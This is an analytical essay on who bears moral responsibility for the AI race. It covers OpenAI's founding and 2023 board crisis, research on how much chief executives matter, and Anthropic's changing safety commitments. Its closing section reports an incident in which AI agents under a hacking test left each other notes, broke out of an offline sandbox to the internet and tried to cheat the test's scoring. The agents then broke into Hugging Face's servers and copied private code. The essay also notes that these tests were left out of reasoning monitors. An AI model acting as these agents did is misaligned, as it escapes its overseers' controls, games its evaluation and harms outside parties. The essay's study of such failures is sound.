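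The prior-fault argument applies the same reasoning to competition. People who helped create a pressure cannot fully use it as an excuse. If OpenAI's leaders had to raise billions and move fast in 2023 because Google, Anthropic and xAI were close behind, we should ask who drew those companies into the race. The argument already weakened Citigroup's case, because the bank had lobbied to loosen its industry's rules. It applies more directly to Altman, who helped start OpenAI and has led it for most of its history.

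The word "fully" matters because the argument has three limits. It bases blame on an earlier choice, so it fails if that choice was reasonable. It applies only to the people who made the choice. A chief executive whom OpenAI hired from outside tomorrow would face the same rivals but have a better excuse than Altman. It also covers only the pressure that a person helped to create, so OpenAI's founders cannot be to blame for all of China's AI programme.

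A person who causes a danger also takes on a greater duty to address it. A drunk driver who realises halfway home that he isn't fit to drive has more reason to pull over than anyone else on the road. Even if we forgave the founders for starting OpenAI in 2015, they would have a stronger duty than a newcomer to look for a way out of the race.

One reply is that the founders meant well. They wanted powerful AI to come from people who cared about safety, whereas drunk drivers don't drink to protect others. Good intentions affect how harshly we judge someone, but they don't settle whether he took enough care. Suppose a man who has had two glasses of wine drives because his friend has had six. His defence is good if the friend was really about to drive, but poor if he never tried to call a taxi. It fails if the friend sees him pull away and chases him in a second car. A critic thinks Google responded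 to OpenAI in roughly the way the friend did.

The founders had at least one chance to examine the plan. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published version, warned Musk that giving away AI research was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. His answer took the question of openness seriously but did not address whether the laboratory should exist.

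Another reply is that nobody could have foreseen the race. In 2005 the philosopher Manuel Vargas illustrated this kind of difficulty with a character called Jeff. At fifteen, Jeff decides to become a jerk because jerks seem to be popular with girls. He succeeds, and as a middle-aged manager he dismisses his staff with casual cruelty, no longer able to see anything wrong with it. If we trace his behaviour back to a choice he controlled, we reach a boy who could not have imagined those employees. It seems unfair to blame the boy for how they were treated, but it also seems odd to excuse the man.

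The founders of OpenAI foresaw much more than Jeff did. They designed the laboratory as a competitor, and they were in a bidding war with DeepMind before it opened. But they underestimated the scale of the race. Sutskever thought in 2017 that AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware, and the four largest American technology companies now spend many times that in a year. The founders can say that they did not expect a race this big, which reduces their fault for its size, but they can't deny that they expected a race. This defense is weaker for each later founder, because Amodei had seen what became of OpenAI, and Musk had seen that and Anthropic too. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, Musk also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

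The best defense of OpenAI's founders is that the race was already under way. In 2015, Google, DeepMind and Facebook were competing for researchers, and one of the people OpenAI hoped to hire was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. The founders therefore bear only part of the responsibility for the pressure they later felt. But they are still responsible for what OpenAI added to the race, and the release of ChatGPT is the strongest evidence that it added a lot.

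The philosopher David Danks has made the related claim that AI companies today generate much of the race narrative themselves. If he is right, a chief executive who uses the race as a defense helps to produce it each time he gives an interview. The emails lend this some support. If every company followed Musk's rule of overestimating competitors, they would race even if they had no other reason to. Danks's claim has limits, though, because the salaries, the processors and Google's response to ChatGPT were real, and a company that stopped talking about the race would still lose customers to a better model.

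### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's founders had tried to guard against a leader who put winning first. The non-profit's board controlled the profit-making subsidiary, and the board's duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity. Investors had no seats on the board, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no vote on who ran the company.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They were Sutskever; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. The other two were Altman and Brockman, who resigned that day. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

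Altman went home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "government-in-exile". The phrase comes from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the blogger thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #16*. Over the weekend Murati sided with Altman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. The directors also reportedly asked Amodei to take over, but he declined.

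On the Monday, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. In the letter, they said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and only D'Angelo kept his seat.

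Toner later gave some of the reasons that the board had withheld. She said that the directors had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). If so, the release that did most to speed up the race happened without the knowledge of the directors, whose consent Altman had once offered as a safeguard. His 2015 promise covered only technology that might endanger humanity, and few people would have said that of ChatGPT at the time. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reports that Toner also said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She had also praised Anthropic in a paper for delaying Claude, and Altman allegedly responded by trying to get the other directors to remove her, The Decoder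 reports.

Bret Taylor, who became chair after Altman's return, expressed disappointment that Toner kept returning to these matters. OpenAI pointed to a law firm's review that found safety concerns were not the reason for the dismissal. The review also found a breakdown in trust and concluded that the board had not needed to dismiss Altman. According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley object that OpenAI has never released the report or explained how the lawyers reached that conclusion. Each side has an interest in its own version, and outsiders cannot check the report, which might settle the dispute.

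### Did the system restore its leader?

On one reading, the competitive system determined the outcome of these five days. The board had full legal power to remove Altman, but employees and investors reversed its decision within days. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Microsoft needed OpenAI's models for its products. These interests could produce the reversal without anyone acting out of malice. When Liv Boeree, a science communicator, called in a TED talk for AI leaders willing to stop playing Moloch's game, a researcher answered that such leaders might simply lose their jobs. What happened to Toner and her colleagues suggests that directors face the same risk.

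The board did not dismiss Altman for going too fast, and investors did not force him out for being cautious. The episode therefore doesn't test the claim that a chief executive who slowed down would be removed. If anything, it weakens that claim in his case, because few chief executives have had such clear proof that their staff would leave with them. After November 2023 he had more room to hold back than almost anyone in the industry. Staff and investors may have backed him because he was making them rich, and they might have deserted him if he had stopped, but he could not know that without trying. He kept his job when OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026.

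The staff's letter is also relevant to the ten scientists who could have stopped a weapons project if three of them had left. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos feared taking a stand alone, whereas OpenAI's employees took one together over a weekend and succeeded, though their aim was to restore their leader. This was easy because everyone could see how many others had signed and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Employees who wanted a company to slow down would need similar assurances, and a rival is unlikely to offer them jobs for doing so.

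On the other reading, November 2023 shows that Altman was unusually hard to replace. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and neither could hold the company together. Seven hundred employees threatened to resign over his dismissal, which they would not have done if leaders were interchangeable. On this reading, Altman also cannot say that someone else would have done the same, because his own staff evidently did not believe it.

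The two readings are more compatible than they first appear. Altman was hard to replace at OpenAI, but if the board had held out, he and most of the staff would probably have continued their work at Microsoft, with no non-profit board above them. Removing him might have ruined the company without slowing the race much.

Another possible explanation for Altman's return is that the board was poorly prepared. The directors surprised their main investor, had not agreed on a successor, and refused to say what Altman had done, although Sutskever had compiled some seventy pages of messages as evidence. Staff who heard only a vague phrase about candour had little reason to side with them. A better-prepared board might have won, in which case the outcome is weaker evidence about either capitalism or Altman than people on both sides tend to assume.

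### Toner's conclusion

Toner returned to the subject in November 2026 in an interview with Nilay Patel for The Verge's podcast. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that when he asked whether she would vote to dismiss Altman again, she said "of course" and added that the directors had known it would be painful. She said her position on whether Altman is trustworthy was clear, but that if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, we are in a bad position. She wants different structures that involve more people and more points of view.

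Toner voted to dismiss Altman for dishonesty and blames him, but she also thinks that replacing him with a better man would not make the arrangement safe.

OpenAI's founders had once held the same principle. In August 2017, while they were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company, an adviser's notes recorded that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. The following month, Sutskever wrote to Musk that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. The Tech Emails Files includes the message. They kept Musk from taking control, but the structure they built instead failed its first serious test six years later, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned.

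OpenAI's present structure still relies heavily on the same few people. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Directors who sit on both boards have to supervise themselves, and it is hard to imagine them doing what Toner did.

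### How much leaders matter

Five days at one company cannot show how much chief executives matter in general. Economists and management researchers have tried to measure their effect, which is hard mainly because companies do not choose their leaders at random. A firm that does well under a new chief executive might have done well anyway.

Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar studied this in *Managing with Style* (2003) by following about 500 top executives who changed jobs among some 600 large American companies. If a manager borrows heavily at one firm and the next firm starts to borrow heavily when he arrives, the habit is probably his. They found many such habits in how much firms borrowed, invested and bought other companies. Once the firm, the year and other characteristics were accounted for, who the managers were explained about five percentage points more of the variation in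 return on assets, a measure of profit.

This does not quite prove that the managers caused the changes, because a board that has already decided to expand may hire someone known for expanding. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tested that possibility in 2013 by studying chief executives who left for reasons their boards had not planned, such as death or illness. Company policies did not change unusually much afterwards. On this evidence, much of what looks like a manager's style may come from the board choosing a manager who fits its plans.

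Other researchers estimate how much of the difference in performance between companies is due to the industry, the company, the year and the chief executive. Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor first did this in 1972, using 20 years of data on 167 companies. Changes of leader accounted for 14.5 per cent of the variation in profit margins but only 6.5 per cent of the variation in sales. Industry and company together explained about half the variation in margins. Some recent studies attribute more than a third of the variation in profitability to the chief executive.

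Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that much of the measured effect of chief executives on profits could be luck. Suppose that dice decided every company's profits and that each chief executive served for five years. Some would roll high numbers several years running and look talented. The average of five independent rolls has a fifth of the variance of a single roll, so a simple study would attribute 20 per cent of the variation in profits to chief executives who had contributed nothing. With three-year terms, the figure would be 33 per cent. Fitza compared published estimates with what chance alone would produce and concluded that the real effect might be only about 4 or 5 per cent. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that he had made errors and that a better statistical method shows an effect well above chance. Fitza stood by his conclusion, and the dispute continues.

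Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found a cleaner test by studying countries. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), they looked at 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of these deaths was unrelated to the economy, so if growth changed unusually sharply afterward, the leaders must have mattered. They found that growth did change this way. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five in six, raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. This very large effect came from autocracies, and they found no clear effect of leaders' deaths on growth in democracies.

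None of these studies measured safety, and a leader who barely affects profits might still decide whether his company tests a model properly. The studies also compare leaders only with their actual successors. If boards only appoint ambitious people who want to win, replacing one with another will change little, and we can't infer from the results what someone like Rotblat would have done in the job.

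Jones and Olken's contrast between autocracies and democracies is the finding most relevant to OpenAI. A leader's character matters most where nobody can overrule him. OpenAI's board had the formal power to overrule Altman, but he survived its one attempt to use that power, and his character mattered more afterward.

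## Anthropic, from a promise to pause alone to a call for everyone to slow down

OpenAI's founders relied on a board to restrain whoever ran the company. Anthropic instead published a promise in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, saying that it might be impossible for any company to meet such standards alone. In September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

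### The case for a careful company

Amodei told CBS News that AI is an experiment and that Anthropic is trying to put "bumpers or guardrails" on it (*Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explains how one company could make a whole industry safer through what he calls a race to the top. The company publishes safety techniques for others to copy, and it wins staff and customers by behaving responsibly, until its rivals have to do the same. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

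This is a better argument than the "someone worse" defence that OpenAI's founders used about Google, because a company can set an example without winning. Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he says the example works best when the leading company sets it, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in order to race to the top, and that it draws its rivals into both races.

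### When joining a race lowers the risk

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a careful company builds superintelligence first, and 30 per cent if any of its rivals does. I invented these numbers to show what the case for joining the race requires. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 30 per cent. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk is 22.5 per cent, halfway between 15 and 30.

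Now suppose that one more strong competitor makes everyone hurry, which adds 10 percentage points to the risk no matter who wins. The risk would then be 25 per cent if the careful company wins and 40 per cent if a rival does. The average is 32.5 per cent, so the company would have done better to stay out.

Suppose *w* is the careful company's chance of winning, *g* is the gap between its risk and its rivals', and *s* is the risk its entry adds by speeding everyone up. Joining lowers the total risk only if *wg*, here 7.5 points, is greater than *s*. A race to the top makes this condition easier to meet. If the company's example also cut its rivals' risk by 5 points, the total would fall by another 2.5 points on average, and joining would be worthwhile as long as the extra speed added less than 10 points.

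The calculation assumes that only the first system built poses a risk. If a rival builds its own system a month later, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.70, or 40.5 per cent. So the careful company also has to use its lead to stop the second system or protect people from it.

Anthropic can cite evidence that it influenced its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's, as Anthropic (2026) says in explaining its new policy, and some companies copied its filters against biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with similar policies and say that these policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. However, a written policy does not show how much safer a company's models are.

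Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up the race. Amodei's admission that being ahead accelerates the field is the clearest evidence that *s* is above zero. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, Anthropic is the main source of pressure on OpenAI. As Anthropic has grown, *w* and *s* have probably both risen, so its success does not strengthen the case for joining.

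The size of *g* is also doubtful. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's in July, though less severe. Each founder of an AI company has estimated for himself how much more careful he would be than the people already in the race. They cannot all have been much more careful than their rivals, and none was a neutral judge.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, and required stricter safeguards at each one. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their capabilities outpaced its safeguards.

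Anthropic's promise to pause had an escape clause. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly for imminent catastrophe. Under the second version, which went much further, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed or was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and would then make the case to the US government for regulation. The promise was always conditional, but Williams and Freund say the company let people think it was binding.

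Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the results do not prove that the risk is high. Governments had also acted slowly, and the political mood had turned towards competition and growth. In addition, no company could meet the strictest standards alone. RAND, a research institute, has said that the security needed to keep a model safe from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

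An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. Anthropic also argued that if it fell behind, less responsible companies would lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals, as well as reports on its models' risks every three to six months. For future safeguards, Anthropic's old policy was to start with strict ones, which it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stricter ones if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

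Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted most of it. They argue that the prospect of a costly pause gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, and they prefer an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release dangerous models, and that other companies will use its retreat as an excuse to weaken their own policies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treats the change as a question of trust. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for it, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky may therefore not have broken his own word, but a company's promise is supposed to bind the people who join later.

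Competition is a weak excuse for withdrawing the promise, because Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the commitment. The ambiguity of the tests and the change in Washington were harder to foresee. Even so, Anthropic could have presented the 2023 policy more clearly as a plan that depended on others.

### Promises to pause, alone and together

In the first version of the race between two companies, the prisoner's dilemma, a company that has promised to be careful whatever its rival does gets 1 if the rival races, and would get 2 if it broke its promise and raced too. The promise also gives the rival no reason to slow down, because the rival gets 4 by racing and only 3 by being careful too. The promise goes untested while dangerous models are years away, but the company will be tempted to drop it when they are close. According to Semafor, one of Anthropic's board members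 compared the old policy to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses's crew refused to untie him, but Anthropic could rewrite its own policy.

A promise to be careful only if the rival is careful avoids the worst outcome, but it isn't enough by itself in this version of the race, because each company still gains by breaking the agreement and scoring 4 instead of 3. A penalty of more than 1 point for cheating would remove the temptation. Repeated dealings might also remove it. If one breach ends the agreement for good, a company that cheats gains 1 point at once and loses 1 in every later round, so it gains nothing overall if it expects at least one more round. But a company that thinks its next model might win the race outright expects fewer rounds, so the agreement weakens as the danger grows.

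A conditional promise works much better in the second version, where a company that races alone gets only 2.5. Neither company wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. To keep the agreement, each only needs to believe that the other is more than two thirds likely to be careful, and inspectors could give it that confidence.

The wording of the condition also matters. If a company will pause only when all four of its rivals do, and each is 90 per cent likely to agree independently of the rest, the chance that all four agree is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* made this complaint about an Anthropic pledge in June 2026 that applied only if every rival did the same. It called this a pledge the company would never have to keep, "because one of them never will". A promise that depended only on the closest rivals would be harder to escape.

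Alaga and Schuett had worked out such a scheme in their 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause related work too. They resume once they have adequate safeguards. This turns a promise to pause if others do into a procedure with a definite trigger, but ambiguous test results would be a problem, as they were for Anthropic.

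### The staff letter and a resignation

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to IFP, a Washington think tank, they claimed that the companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that governments should create the option to slow it down. The AI Daily Brief reports that they signed as individuals and thought competition prevented any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signers did not want a pause, but wanted companies to be able to slow down later.

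The letter removes one excuse for staying silent, because AI researchers can now read the names of more than a thousand people who share their doubts. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos had no easy way to find out who shared theirs. AI researchers also have far more control together than any of them has alone, as OpenAI's staff showed when they got Altman back. The 2026 signers appealed to the government, which was easier than making demands of their employers but probably less effective.

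Employees share responsibility with the chief executive, and how much they bear depends on what they know, what they work on and how hard they would be to replace. Someone who designs systems to automate AI research does more to speed up the race than someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour, even if both signed the letter. A senior researcher whose departure would delay a project bears more responsibility than a junior one.

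Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and complained that the companies were too focused on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said executives who chose sensible words for the press expressed fear in private.

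Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found replies like this more shocking than the resignation. His title is unfair, because fearing that your work may kill people is different from threatening to kill them. But anyone who holds Hubinger's belief and stays owes the public an explanation of how his work lowers the risk. A safety researcher may find this easy to explain, but he also has to account for any help his work gives the company in the race.

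Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon did not say what people should do about the danger. This would be a serious failing in a legislator, but an employee who reports a danger doesn't need to have a solution, and Coxon had already done more than most by giving up his stock. Unlike Rotblat, he could also say publicly why he was leaving. In Alberto's account, Coxon's resignation brought worries about AI safety into the mainstream.

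### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned, but he does not present it as a reply. He says he changed his mind because of the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

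He had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Slowing down in 2023, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean that training continues, but companies take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders confirm that it is.

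His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes agreement difficult.
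3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it.

The steps address the problem of trust between companies. Evaluators could tell each company whether its rivals were being careful, which matters most if the race is an assurance game. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the limits in the second step would also need to be enforced with penalties.

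Altman agreed that the industry should control the pace of frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not prevent accidents inside the laboratories. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei, according to Alberto. President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

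Amodei had said that companies could not coordinate fully without an exemption from competition law. Charles Prince of Citigroup described the same difficulty to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), Altman answered that companies did not need to wait for an exemption before they began. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported slowing down as long as a handful of organisations did not control the process.

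Altman also rejected competitive pressure as an excuse, writing in a statement quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". If OpenAI is reckless later, it would be hard for him to blame American competition, though he could still cite competition from China.

### What the companies had done by December

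Anthropic announced in October that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had company hardware, desks and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators published. Thezvi thinks the companies are doing something useful but have not delivered the full access they promised. Unlike banks, which do not choose their supervisors, the companies also choose their own evaluators.

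On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists them as compulsory risk assessments, including for models that a company uses only internally; independent testing and audits; embedded evaluators; a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next one; and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Authorities could stop the training or release of a model that failed to meet those standards.

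Anthropic also announced limits on its own work. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long.

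Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides for itself when it is ready and which research counts as safety work. Anthropic also kept releasing other products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models ten days before its shares began trading in November. The critic still believes that the company delayed something, because it told investors so in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

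In February, Anthropic's reason was that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors raced ahead. If the delay is real, it weakens that reason, because nine months later the company was able to hold back a model on its own. Its share price rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day. This doesn't show that it could afford a year-long pause. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, had also slowed down that autumn by pausing some of its work, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

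OpenAI published its own proposals on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It wants limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and proof of adequate safeguards before a company crosses each new threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, so it still lacked the information that an assurance game requires. Amodei's second step had produced proposals but no common limit on speed. On the third step, Amodei welcomed a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which falls far short of an agreement to slow down.

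### The charge of a corporate plot, and the charge of hypocrisy

Many people thought the warnings were a trick. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed for a stock listing that would value it at nearly $1 trillion. Some critics say that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the product is, or distracts from present harms. Others suspect that the big companies want rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

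Alexander gives three replies. First, experts without a stake in the companies are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's highest prize for work on the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about its dangers. Second, the leaders' fears are older than their companies. Amodei was already debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013. Third, he thinks such a plot would be very stupid. Anthropic's prospectus supports this point, because in it the company warned investors that safety measures could slow it down and reduce its revenue.

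These replies refute the theory that the leaders don't believe what they say. But they also make the moral case against the leaders harder to answer. If Amodei is sincere about the danger, he isn't guilty of dishonesty, but he is knowingly helping to build something he thinks could be catastrophic, and his reasons for joining the race have to be good enough to justify that.

Alexander also shows that Amodei wanted cooperation early. At OpenAI in 2017, Amodei hired an adviser named Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei took up the idea of a common slowdown before he had shares to sell.

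Asking for a rule while continuing to race is not hypocritical in itself. Someone who votes for higher taxes doesn't have to send the government extra money before the increase takes effect. He would be a hypocrite if he campaigned for the tax while paying a lobbyist to stop it, or if he condemned his neighbours for not paying extra when he didn't either. Even a hypocrite's warning can be true, as when a smoker tells his son that cigarettes cause cancer.

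Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed by this standard. In 2024 it asked for changes to weaken parts of SB 1047, a California safety bill, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it backed SB 53, a narrower California law. That year its co-founder Jack Clark criticised New York's RAISE Act as a risk to smaller companies, and the bill's author, Alex Bores, replied that it covered only companies spending over $100 million on training a model. Williams and Freund wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's efforts to win stronger rules lagged behind what its own argument required. Amodei's five principles partly meet that criticism. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they obey the rules.

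### Is it enough to ask for common rules?

The philosopher Elizabeth Cripps considers a similar question about climate change, which no driver can stop by leaving his car at home. In *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), she distinguishes between doing what would be your share under a fair collective scheme, helping victims or reducing harm directly, and promoting the collective action that would solve the problem. She argues that the duty to promote collective action comes first. A person who cycles everywhere but does nothing to change policy may avoid contributing to the harm himself but neglect what would help most.

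Applied to AI, this favours a leader who campaigns effectively for binding rules over one who quietly resigns. It also requires more than saying that rules would be welcome. Amodei's detailed public proposals count for more than the request Prince made to regulators at a private dinner, provided that Anthropic's lobbyists work for the same rules.

But as a frontier AI company, Anthropic is itself responsible for a large part of the problem it wants governments to solve. One driver's emissions are a tiny part of the total, so changing policy matters much more than changing his own habits. If a single household produced a third of the world's emissions, people would expect it to cut them as well as sign a petition.

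Restraint can also promote collective action. In an assurance game, a company that slows down where others can check it gives its rivals better reason to do the same. A 14-day wait that evaluators confirmed might therefore do more good than a longer one that nobody could see. Amodei has a duty to take such steps as far as the company reasonably can, and events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that it can do more than it claimed in February.

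Amodei still rejects a complete pause as both infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states might build AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what rivals do. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, including China. If the other two reasons would lead him to refuse even that, competition is not what forces Anthropic to continue, and Amodei cannot use it as an excuse.

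## The break-in at Hugging Face and who answered for it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that uses software to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The attack is hard to blame on either a named leader or competition, because nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI ordered it, and it gave OpenAI no advantage over its rivals.

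OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack software. OpenAI meant the agents taking the test to work separately and without internet access. But some tasks may have had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They began leaving notes for one another on an internal service, found a way through it to the internet, and looked for ways to cheat. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

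METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. They had already worked out the answers but expected the scoring program to check how they had found them. OpenAI's program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

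Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### What people at OpenAI decided

OpenAI's technical report and its shorter public account describe several human decisions and failures that came before the attack. The two documents mostly identify the people involved by role.

| When | What people did or failed to do | Who, as far as is known |
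|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | Ran the agents without the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure their full abilities | Unknown, but this was normal practice for such tests |
| Before the tests | Left these tests out of a system that monitors agents' written reasoning | Unknown |
| Late May | Saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet, but did not get the news to those who later needed it | An internal team |
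| 27 June | Traced suspicious network activity to the test and advised that it need not stop | On-call response staff |
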